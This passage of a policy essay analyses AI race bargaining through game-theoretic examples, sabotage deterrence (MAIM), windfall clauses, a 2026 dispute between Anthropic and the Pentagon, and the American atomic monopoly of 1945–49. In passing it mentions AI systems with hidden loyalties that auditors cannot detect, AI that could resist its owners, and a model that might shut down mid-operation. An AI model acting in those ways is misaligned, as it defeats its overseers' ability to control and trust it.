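*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, makes forecasts in a similar way and also uses the index to detect sudden accelerations, though only after they have begun. For the Chinese trend as a whole, scaling01's 90% interval runs from December 28, 2026, to June 18, 2027. A developer whose pause ended in March could be ten weeks too late if the early date was right. The interval also depends on the old trend continuing, with no allowance for a theft of weights, a new way of distilling models, or export rules like those of November 2026. Any of these could move the date by more than the interval's full width.

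## What bargaining power a lead gives

A developer whose rivals needed two more years to catch up could ask them to slow down, or ask a government for chips, money or a say in the law. How much it got would depend on what each side expected to happen if the talks failed. The better a party would do without an agreement, the better the offer it can hold out for.

### Dividing a prize

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how negotiations between two parties should end. In its simplest form, each side gets what it could expect without an agreement, plus half of whatever the agreement adds. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how a lead changes the result.

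Suppose everything two developers could gain from AGI is worth 1. Without an agreement, they race, with a 40% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. An agreement removes that danger. Two equal rivals each have a 50% chance of winning the race, and it ends well 60% of the time, so each expects 0.3 without an agreement. The agreement adds 0.4 to their combined total, and splitting that gain equally leaves each with 0.5.

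Suppose instead that one of them has a 90% chance of winning. Without an agreement, the leader expects 0.54 and the follower 0.06. The agreement still adds 0.4, which they split equally, so the leader gets 0.74 and the follower 0.26. A longer lead would also give the leader time for safety work, which might cut the risk of disaster to 10%. The leader would then get 0.86 with an agreement and 0.81 without one, a gain of only 0.05.

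| Situation | Leader expects without a deal | Leader gets with a deal | Leader gains by agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, 40% risk | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Leader with a 90% chance of winning, 40% risk | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Same leader, 10% risk | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.05 |

If p is the leader's chance of winning and d is the risk of disaster, the leader gets p(1 − d) + d/2 under an agreement. Its gain from agreeing is d/2, which doesn't depend on p. A larger lead improves the leader's terms, but the leader loses interest in an agreement only if it thinks the risk of disaster has fallen.

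Real agreements also have drawbacks, such as inspections, delays and the chance that the other side cheats. If these reduced two developers' combined gain by 0.12, each would still gain 0.14 when facing a 40% risk, but both would lose by signing when facing a 10% risk. So a developer with a very long lead might be able to get excellent terms but have no reason to want an agreement. Anthropic's claim that talks with China go best from a large American lead is probably right about the terms, but such a lead could also leave the US government with little interest in talking.

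Developers bargain based on how large they believe the risk is. A leader that estimates the risk at 10% when it is 40% will reject an agreement it badly needs.

The two sides may also disagree about their chances of winning. Suppose both put the risk at 10%, the leader thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, and the follower thinks its own chance is 40%. The leader won't accept less than 0.81 of the prize, or the follower less than 0.36. That adds up to 1.17, so no division satisfies both. At a 40% risk they would need only 0.78 between them and could still agree. Rendall and colleagues worry that, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, two countries could go to war with each believing it had a good chance of winning. Estimates of China's lag in 2026 ran from about five weeks to eight months, a range wide enough to allow such a disagreement. The leader can't settle it by announcing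 how far ahead it is, because it has an obvious reason to exaggerate.

### Promises from a party that is growing stronger

Two sides that agree on all the facts can still fail to reach a settlement. James Fearon explained why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), a standard article on why countries fight when a deal would leave both better off. A party that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to respect today's terms, because it will soon be able to demand better ones and nobody can enforce its promise. Political scientists call this the commitment problem.

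Suppose two projects in different countries are level today, and both know that one of them will be far ahead in a year. The leader will then be able to take 0.86 of the prize and leave its rival 0.14. To avoid trouble now, it promises the rival 0.4. But keeping that promise would mean giving up 0.26 a year later, so the rival expects to get only 0.14. If the rival can sabotage the project now, keeping the two level but destroying 30% of the prize, each will get 0.35. The rival prefers 0.35 to 0.14, so it attacks, although both would have been better off with 0.6 and 0.4. It would attack even if sabotage destroyed 70% of the prize, because it would still get 0.15.

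The faster and larger the expected shift in power, the stronger the temptation to act early. Rendall and colleagues note that analysts since Thucydides have seen uneven growth as a cause of war, and an intelligence explosion would produce very uneven growth. They add that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Even a leader that intended no harm would face this problem, because its rivals would be reacting to what it could do later.

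The obvious remedy is for the stronger party to give up something it can't take back while the two are still nearly level. Published research and model weights that the rival already holds are good examples. A promise to share profits later would work less well, because the stronger party could break it. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI might itself let countries make binding commitments, though they think this could help with coercion as well as cooperation. For instance, an agreement could be carried out by an AI system that neither side can change alone. Each side would first have to be confident that the other had not secretly made the system loyal to itself, and auditors are not yet good at detecting hidden loyalties.

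*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists credible promises of non-aggression and benefit sharing among the questions that still need work. Researchers in the field do not seem to have resolved them.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

A follower can improve its position by making the leader's worse. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that major powers may soon deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might start with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centers.

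Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that states already have the means and motives to create, and suggesting how to keep it stable, rather than recommending attacks. They contrast this with proposals to seize a monopoly through superintelligence, or for a single project to use advanced AI to destroy everyone else's chips.

The earlier illustration, in which the leader has a 90% chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 10%, shows why a follower might like this idea. Suppose the follower can credibly threaten to attack the leader's data centers if talks fail, and that an attack would cut the leader's chance of winning to 60% and raise the risk of disaster, now including war, to 30%. The leader's share under an agreement falls from 0.86 to 0.57, but its gain from agreeing rises from 0.05 to 0.15. The threat therefore strengthens the leader's reason to negotiate,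 which its long lead had weakened. But if talks fail anyway and the follower carries out the threat, everyone faces a 30% risk of disaster instead of 10%.

Barnett and Scher think such a standoff is stable only while countries can see and sabotage each other's projects. Security at the leading projects would have to be strong enough to keep model weights away from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival states to get in. A careful developer, however, would try to keep out even the best-equipped attackers, and if it succeeded, rivals could no longer deter it by threatening sabotage.

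Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against Racing to AGI* that if a project could withstand cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten it only with missiles, and a country that fired missiles at a nuclear power's data center would risk nuclear war. They also expect that better algorithms and hardware, and training spread across many sites, will make big data centers unnecessary at some point. A rival would then have no obvious target. This worry is more pressing now that Anthropic has disclosed how little computing power it used to train most of its 2026 models, although developers still need many chips for experiments.

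Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as equally high in a world of threatened sabotage and in one where the United States races for control of AI through a national project. But they think the national project carries a greater risk of losing control of AI. Someone who expects a government to try for a long lead might therefore accept deterrence through threats of sabotage as the less bad option. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that such deterrence at least slows both sides down.

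All of this concerns states rather than companies. OpenAI can't threaten to bomb Anthropic's data centers, and neither company could protect its own from a foreign military. A company years ahead would need its government's protection, and the government could ask for a lot in return.

### What developers have pledged

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the best-known promise by a developer about somebody else's lead. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for precautions. It therefore promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

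OpenAI promised that if a rival that shared its values was ahead, it would stop competing and help that rival, which would have made the rival's lead longer. OpenAI asked for nothing in return, which makes sense only if it feared a disaster more than it wanted to reach AGI first. It also kept for itself the decision about whether a rival shared its values. By 2026 every large developer could argue that it was such a rival, and none had stopped competing to help another.

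The promise seems to have lapsed in practice. In April 2026 Sam Altman published new principles, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as more focused on the present and more political than the charter. They include nothing about stepping aside, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. Omitting the promise doesn't quite revoke it, but a leading developer would be unwise to count on OpenAI's help.

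Another promise tied to AGI ended in the same month. For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had included a clause that would cancel Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Willison noticed that the clause appeared to end on April 27. Counting Anthropic's withdrawn commitment to pause, developers have now dropped or rewritten three promises about a future stage of AI before that stage arrived. Three is a small sample, but these cases fit the theory that such promises are easy to make when AGI is far off and become harder to keep as it approaches.

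A windfall clause tries to deal with this by getting companies to commit early. Under this proposal, which O'Keefe and colleagues published in 2020, companies promise to give away a large part of any extremely large profits from AI. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added it to Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, in which a team's enmity measures how much it minds losing to a rival. When the winner gives away much of the prize, there is less to fight over, and enmity matters less. If companies pledge a share τ, the enmity e in the model becomes

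e(1 − τ)/(1 − τw)

where w measures how much less a company values the donations than its own profits. It is 0 if the company thinks they are just as good and 1 if it thinks they are worthless.

In the original model, a lead of 0.25 with an enmity of 0.5 gave a 50% risk of disaster. If the companies pledge half the prize and w is 0.2, the enmity falls to about 0.28, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.9, and the risk drops to 10%. Despite the pledge, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.81, and the follower's rises from 0.25 to about 0.59. A pledge of 56% would remove the risk altogether.

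Bova and colleagues find that companies benefit most from signing when the race is most dangerous. If they sign before anyone is clearly ahead, a suitable clause can in theory guarantee complete safety and leave every company better off on average. The clause would take effect only once all competitors had signed, to stop companies from waiting for others to go first. Companies rarely want to withdraw even after they learn who is ahead.

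A company with a very long lead is an exception. With a lead of 0.5 and the same enmity, the leader can already take every precaution and expects a payoff of 1. Signing the clause would reduce that to 0.9 and make nobody safer, so a leader that cared only about its own payoff would refuse. If it had signed years earlier, it would have a reason to back out, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with such profits might become powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it. The clause is therefore most useful for preventing a close race, and can do little to restrain a company that is already far ahead unless somebody is strong enough to enforce it.

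### A leader against its own government

A government is the most likely to enforce such a promise, and in 2026 the United States government and Anthropic tested each other's bargaining power. The facts come mostly from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

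That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing laws were written without anticipating what AI makes possible in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred.

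On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He also said that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns or would ever have a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

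Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

Hegseth's two threats contradict each other, as the district court pointed out, since a company can't easily be both a danger to national security and essential to it. As bargaining moves, though, they suit different kinds of supplier, because a government can expel only the suppliers it can replace and has to compel the rest.

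The department was able to replace Anthropic, but the move took a little over six months. By September 10 it had moved 90% of its classified AI work to other companies' models, according to its technology chief (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*), and it expected to finish by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). During the move, the department still needed Claude. Anthropic complained in court that the department required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding contractors to use the model.

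Even so, Anthropic had some leverage. Right after the blacklisting, the department was still pursuing a contract and told the company "we are very close here". In August the government was discussing the use of Mythos in several sensitive areas. These talks are hard to explain unless Anthropic had something officials couldn't get elsewhere. But that leverage was not enough to win the argument over the two restrictions.

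If Anthropic had led by two years, the next-best supplier's models would have handled tasks only about a hundredth as long as Anthropic's could, at the rate of progress METR measured. Expelling Anthropic would then have meant giving up most of what AI could do for the military, so the department would have had a much stronger reason either to accept the restrictions or to take the models by force. A longer lead should make a government willing to concede more for the company's cooperation, but it also increases what the government gains by seizing the models. The company's bargaining power then depends on how hard the models are to seize.

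Once the department was running the military version of Claude, Anthropic had no access to the model and could not see how it was used. The two restrictions existed only in the contract. A government that seized a company's current model could therefore use it without the company's help, except where training had made the model refuse. It would have more trouble getting the next model. At METR's rate, a model that nobody improves is about ten times behind within a year, so the researchers' freedom to leave may be a leading company's best protection.

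### What the courts have allowed

The law limits how hard a government can pressure a company, but the courts have disagreed about where the limit is. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the district court ruled that the administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She found that officials had no real evidence that the company would sabotage its models, and she blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She also wrote that the department could choose another supplier.

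Hegseth had made a second designation under a different law, and on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority thought it reasonable to fear that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during an active conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

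The company asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive. For now, the government can severely punish a leading developer for refusing its terms, at least in military contracting.

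People disagree about whether that is good. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which backed the government in the appeal, says a supplier can criticize the government or decline its business but can't expect "a private veto over lawful operations". Supporters of public control of advanced AI have reason to take this argument seriously, because a transfer of control would end the company's veto. In a petition described in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment whenever they refuse the Pentagon's demands. Its lawyer had told the court in May that a government unhappy with a model could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

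Both arguments seem partly right. A private company should not decide how an elected government fights wars. But officials who punish a company for its opinions are not the kind of accountable authority that most supporters of a transfer have in mind.

### When a leader would hand over control

If a government can't or won't take control by force, control can be transferred only if the leader agrees. Suppose, in another invented example, that the leader has a 90% chance of winning if it keeps control, and that a public body could end the race and reduce the risk of disaster to 5%. The leader then has to consider how much it values AGI under public control compared with AGI under its own, and how likely a government is to take its systems anyway and leave it with nothing.

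| Risk of disaster if the leader keeps control | Chance of a forced takeover | Lowest value of public control at which it hands over |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 57% |
| 10% | 0% | 85% |
| 40% | 50% | 28% |
| 10% | 50% | 43% |

A leading developer that thinks the danger is small and sees no threat from the government will hand over control only if it considers public control nearly as good as its own. It will accept a much worse arrangement if it is frightened of its own systems or expects the government to take control anyway. A government with a credible legal power to take over could therefore obtain a voluntary transfer without using that power.

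A developer with a long lead usually has less to gain from transferring control to a public body, because it is more confident of winning and has had more time for safety work. Its staff may also have got used to being in charge. Yet this is when outsiders have the most reason to want a transfer. The exception is a leader that uses its time to study its systems and finds that they are more dangerous than it thought. It might want help badly, and it would still have time to ask for it.

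How much a developer values public control depends on who would exercise it. Anthropic writes that responsibility for the most advanced AI should rest with democratically elected governments, not authoritarian ones. In his public reply to Hegseth, Amodei also accepted that the department makes military decisions and companies don't, but he could not "in good conscience" agree to two particular uses. A developer with these views might transfer control to a body bound by clear laws and answerable to independent courts, but refuse it to an official who wants every use the law has not yet forbidden. The events of 2026 have probably made American developers less willing to trust the executive branch alone.

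The best time to arrange a transfer of control to a public body is before anyone knows who will be far ahead, because any developer might still end up needing protection from the winner. The arrangement would have to include early steps that are hard to reverse, such as giving the public body joint control over chips or model weights. A leader might prefer to keep sole control until its rivals had accepted restrictions, as the United States proposed for atomic weapons in the Baruch Plan of 1946. Its rivals would then have to rely on its promise to hand over control later, and the leader would have more to give up by keeping that promise as its lead grew.

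## The American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country to have the bomb until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. No AI developer has yet had this kind of lead. During those four years, the US government moved its bomb program from the Army to a civilian commission. It also offered to hand the program to an international authority, but the offer led to no agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied this period in *International Control of Powerful Technology* for lessons that might apply to AI.

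### From the Army to a civilian commission

In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, President Truman urged Congress to pass a bill creating a commission with sweeping powers over atomic energy. The Army, which had run the Manhattan Project to build the bomb, had helped draft the bill. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress and eventually Truman rejected it because it gave the military too much power, an argument that the newly organized atomic scientists pushed especially hard.

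Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement bill on December 20, 1945, that put full-time civilian commissioners in charge and gave them custody of the weapons. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that Groves objected to both provisions and thought the bill weak on security. He expected part-time positions to attract more eminent people. In February 1946, news of Soviet atomic spies strengthened the Army's position, and Truman refused for a time to back civilian control. Congress still passed the bill that summer.

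| Step | Date | Months after Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| Truman backs the first bill | October 3, 1945 | 2 |
| McMahon introduces his bill | December 20, 1945 | 4 |
| Truman signs it | August 1, 1946 | 12 |
| Truman names five commissioners | Late October 1946 | 15 |
| The commission takes over | Midnight, December 31, 1946 | 17 |
| The Senate confirms the commissioners | April 1947 | 20 |
| First Soviet test | August 29, 1949 | 49 |

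About a third of the monopoly had passed before the Atomic Energy Commission was in charge. Passing the law took most of that time. The commissioners took over only about nine weeks after Truman named them. *Initial Report of the Commission* (Atomic Energy Commission, 1947) describes a two-week tour of the main sites, followed by a month of work on property, money, staff and contracts. At the time, the program had more than 5,000 direct employees, and its contractors had more than 50,000.

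Truman's *Executive Order 9816* transferred all fissionable material, weapons, plants, technical information and patents to the Atomic Energy Commission, along with the civilian staff. These are rough equivalents of a model's weights, its data centers and its developer's knowledge. The Army could ask to keep particular items, but if the commission objected, the president would decide.

The commission changed as little as it could. It made the Army's district engineer its acting deputy general manager, told everyone else to continue as before, and took on Groves as a consultant. General Electric, Monsanto, the University of California and other contractors kept running the plants and laboratories. The commission reported that the work never stopped, though it had an interest in saying so.

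*The Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1969) describes a bitter Senate fight over the commissioners' confirmation, with charges ranging from conflict of interest to Communist plots. The commissioners ran the country's most secret program for nearly four months without knowing whether they would keep their jobs.

The commissioners also found little to take over. According to a history in ICAAD's online archive of nuclear documents, the stockpile in April 1947 probably held parts for about seven bombs, none fully assembled. Truman was visibly shocked when David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, told him how few there were. He had had authority over the program all along but had not known what it contained. A public body that took over an AI developer could be similarly surprised by what it found, particularly if the developer had kept its best models private.

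Several things made this transfer easier than a transfer from a private company would be. The government already owned the program, and the Army and the commission both answered to the president. The Army was willing to give up the program, and the Secretary of War urged the commissioners to take over as early as possible. Officials also believed that the Soviet Union was many years behind, so a few months' delay seemed harmless.

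### The plan for an international authority

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin talks on controlling it. The United States adopted no policy this ambitious until after the war. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Their expert advisers, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, completed a detailed plan by March.

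The Acheson-Lilienthal report (*Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, 1946) began from the view that inspection would not be enough. If countries ran their own uranium mines and plants, inspectors would have to work out which activities were peaceful. The plan avoided this by giving a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, ownership of all the mines and a monopoly on every activity with a military use. A country that mined uranium would then be breaking the rules whatever it said the uranium was for. The report contrasted the Authority with an agency that had "merely police-like powers".

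The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that if it collapsed, no country would be left far ahead. Countries could run their own power stations on "denatured" fuel, which was treated to make it hard to use in a bomb. Denaturing turned out to be impractical. The United States would hand over its plants and materials in stages, and its bombs last. The report didn't specify when the United States would stop making bombs, or whether the authority would destroy or keep the existing ones.

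Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. He revised it to return mining and refining to private industry and to add swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack. He also wanted the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto on atomic matters.

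Baruch's plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The plan asked it to give up both before the United States had given up much. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, since Washington could learn what it wanted to know and then back out.

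Baruch presented the plan on June 14, 1946, and offered the world "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal that reversed the order of concessions.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium and dangerous plants | The authority owns all of them | The authority owns the dangerous plants, and private industry mines and refines | Countries keep them |
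| American bombs | Given up at the last stage | Given up at the last stage | Destroyed within three months |
| Punishment | Left open | Swift, possibly by atomic attack | Set by each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Left open | Doesn't apply | Applies |

Baruch put most of his effort into removing the Security Council veto over punishing violations, a change that several critics thought hardly mattered. If a country broke the treaty, the only real sanction would be war, and the others could go to war without the Council's permission. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

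In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission, a different body from the American one, voted for the plan by ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan needed Soviet agreement because it would have controlled Soviet atomic work, so the Soviet abstention was enough to defeat it.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have changed the result. Stalin had been fully committed to building his own bomb since August 1945. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it which sites to attack. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. The American promise to disarm last is also an example of the commitment problem. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a study that concludes the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt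 to make American dominance permanent.

Baruch and his advisers preferred having no agreement to making more concessions, because they expected the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades. By the middle of 1946, the American administration had given up hope of a deal and was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Its opening offer had been remarkable, but the administration would have had more reason to improve it if it had known how soon the monopoly would end.

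The domestic transfer of control also hindered the international one. American scientists were the strongest supporters of international control, but they spent much of 1946 lobbying for civilian control at home and gave Baruch's plan less attention. Truman had picked Baruch largely to please Congress and soon regretted it. A government that tried to take over its own AI companies while negotiating with China might have similar trouble, because it would need the same few experts for both.

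### How long Washington thought it had

American officials tried to estimate how long the Soviet Union would need to build its own bomb. In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's senior science advisers, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. That was about right, but later estimates were much less accurate. The CIA figures in this table come from *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005).

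| Date of estimate | Source | Expected first Soviet bomb | Expected wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1945 | Groves | About 1965 | 20 years | 3 years 9 months |
| October 1946 | CIA | 1950 to 1953 | 3 to 7 years | 2 years 10 months |
| December 1947 | CIA | Probably not before 1953 | At least 5 years | 1 year 8 months |
| July 1948 | CIA | Most likely mid-1953 | 5 years | 1 year 2 months |
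| August 24, 1949 | CIA | Most likely mid-1953 | Nearly 4 years | 5 days |

The CIA's estimates got worse as its analysts did more work. The analysts based them on uranium supplies, which seemed easy to measure. The United States had a near-monopoly on ore that was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1% or 2%. But the analysts were using prewar geological surveys and didn't know that by 1946 the Soviet Union was mining usable deposits in the Urals.

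The analysts had evidence that could have corrected the mistake. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. The only use for so much calcium of that purity was in making uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of the metal. In June the analysts concluded that the Soviet Union could not be producing that much uranium because it didn't have the ore.

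They also assumed that Soviet scientists would take about as long over each step as American scientists had. Steury points out that they ignored spying, captured German scientists, published information and the great advantage of knowing that a bomb could work. The American government had published a semi-technical account of the project in August 1945, and the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. AI developers who are behind benefit in much the same way.

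Secrecy made the errors harder to correct. Bush and Conant disagreed with Groves about how long the monopoly would last, but he controlled the secret information and used security rules to limit debate. Many officials were so sure of the lead that they opposed building a system to detect Soviet tests. According to the National Security Archive, a temporary network did not run routinely until the spring of 1949, just in time to detect the first test. The public was also wrong, but in the other direction. In October 1947 about 60% of Americans thought the Soviet Union was already making bombs in quantity.

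### What the monopoly bought

American officials expected the bomb to help them in negotiations. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, at first hoped to exchange atomic information for a more liberal government in Moscow, and later for a settlement in Eastern Europe. By September 1945 he had given up on both. Byrnes also took a hard line at first, but began offering cooperation when he saw that the bomb wasn't helping him with the Soviets. Relations over Poland, Germany and Iran got worse while the monopoly lasted.

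Stalin doesn't seem to have been very frightened. He thought he could catch up, or offset the bomb with a larger army. He would probably have been even less frightened if he had known how small the American stockpile was. In January 1946 American planners drew up a war plan that called for 196 bombs. The United States had about 7 at the end of that year, 13 a year later and 50 in 1948.

The monopoly had some value. Officials counted on the bomb to help defend Western Europe because American forces had shrunk too much to do so by themselves. The monopoly also let the United States write the proposal that other countries had to vote on. When the Soviet Union first tested a bomb, the United States had more than a hundred. But none of this got the Soviet Union to make political concessions, accept inspections or end its bomb program, which was what the United States had most wanted.

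An AI leader might gain more from its lead than the United States did from its atomic monopoly, because it could offer something its rivals wanted. The United States could threaten to use the bomb but could not share it safely, and its public did not want another war. A company or country with very capable AI could sell or withhold access to it without killing anyone.

### Talk of preventive war

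Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. Several generals, including Curtis LeMay, favored using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Even the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was close to pacifism, called for threatening war, and one listener recalled him arguing for a nuclear attack.

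Here the stronger party considered attacking because its rival was catching up, whereas in the earlier example of the commitment problem a weaker party attacked before its rival could pull further ahead. A leading AI project could face the same temptation near the end of its lead, and sabotaging a rival's data center would seem far less terrible than starting an atomic war.

The United States had good reasons not to attack the Soviet Union. It had few bombs and didn't know where the most important targets were. The Soviet army would probably have occupied much of Europe for at least a year, and millions of people would have died. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that American overconfidence about the lead may also have helped to keep the peace. If Washington had had credible evidence in 1948 that a Soviet bomb was a year away, the case for war would have been much harder to resist. A more accurate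 measurement of the lead might therefore have led to either a better offer or a war. Anyone who wants to measure AI leads more accurately should probably also prepare alternatives to attack for governments that receive the results.

### How far the comparison holds

The American monopoly is a single case, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn against reading too much into its outcome, which one large shock could have changed. They suggest looking instead at how people reacted to information and formed their plans. Much of that would probably apply to AI, including secrecy, overconfidence and officials pursuing conflicting goals, but other parts of the comparison are weaker.

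Governments funded and controlled the early atomic programs, whereas private companies build most advanced AI. This difference matters most for the domestic transfer of control. Truman could transfer the whole Manhattan Project with one order because the government already owned it. A president who tried this with Anthropic or OpenAI would have to deal with several companies, their shareholders, the courts, and employees who had never agreed to work for the government. An international agreement would be harder too. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that organizations like the UN are often ill-suited to direct participation by private companies, and often strongly opposed to it.

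The same paper notes that nuclear energy depends on particular materials unevenly spread around the world. In theory, the Acheson-Lilienthal plan worked because an authority that owned the uranium would control everything made from it. AI software offers no equivalent means of control because anyone can copy it. A spy who stole a model's weights could run them within days on chips that were already installed, without the reactors, ore and years of construction needed to use a stolen bomb design.

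Chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium, because they are hard to make and a few companies dominate the supply. The uranium precedent is discouraging for anyone who hopes to keep a lead by controlling supply. In December 1945 Groves claimed that an Anglo-American trust controlled 97% of the world's uranium output, but the Soviet Union had a bomb less than four years later. Forecasters of China's chip supply have much better information than the CIA had about Soviet activity in the Urals. But like the CIA, they judge a rival by the input that seems scarcest, and Chinese developers have already found ways to do more with fewer chips.

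A Soviet test was also hard to hide once the detection network existed. The White House announced the first one on September 23, 1949. According to the History News Network, this surprised the Soviet government, which hadn't known that the Americans could detect a test. An AI developer can train a model without leaving comparable evidence. People had also seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, while many of the worst AI risks are still theoretical, so it may be harder to win support for plans as radical as those of 1946.

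Perhaps the biggest difference between AI and the atomic bomb is that improvements in AI keep mattering to the leader. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, three years before the Soviet Union did, but once a country could be sure of striking back after an attack, better bombs added little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which the same would be true of AI. The atomic monopoly ended with a single Soviet test in 1949, four years after the first American one. An AI developer could lose its monopoly on one capability after another, every few months, and still be years ahead.

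Unlike bombs, AI systems could also help design their successors and resist their owners. When the Atomic Energy Commission took over the bomb program after 17 months, it found a handful of bombs and a program much as Groves had left it. Over the same length of time, at the rate METR measured in 2026, the length of tasks AI models can handle would grow about 25-fold.

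## Which public body could take over, and how long it would need

The Atomic Energy Commission did not take over the American bomb program until 17 months after Hiroshima, even though the government already owned it. No government is known to run a leading AI developer today, and no public body is ready to. Whether a long lead could end in public control depends on which body would take over and whether it could do so before rivals caught up.

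### What makes a body legitimate

A legitimate body has lawful authority, answers to the people it affects and lets them contest its decisions. It also has to be competent to run what it takes over. Otherwise it would have to leave decisions to the developer's staff, or to the AI itself, even if the law gave it the authority to make them.

In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no lawful authority to order the seizure of the country's steel mills, as Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* recounts. A president who seized an AI company by order alone could expect a similar lawsuit.

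It is hard to hold a secret project accountable. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Truman, then vice president, did not learn of it until Roosevelt died. AGI would also affect everyone in the world, and only about 4.2% of people are American, so even a perfectly democratic American government would answer to a small minority of those affected.

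The government's June 2026 order against Anthropic, for example, was hard to contest. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the Commerce Department sent the company a letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, telling it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

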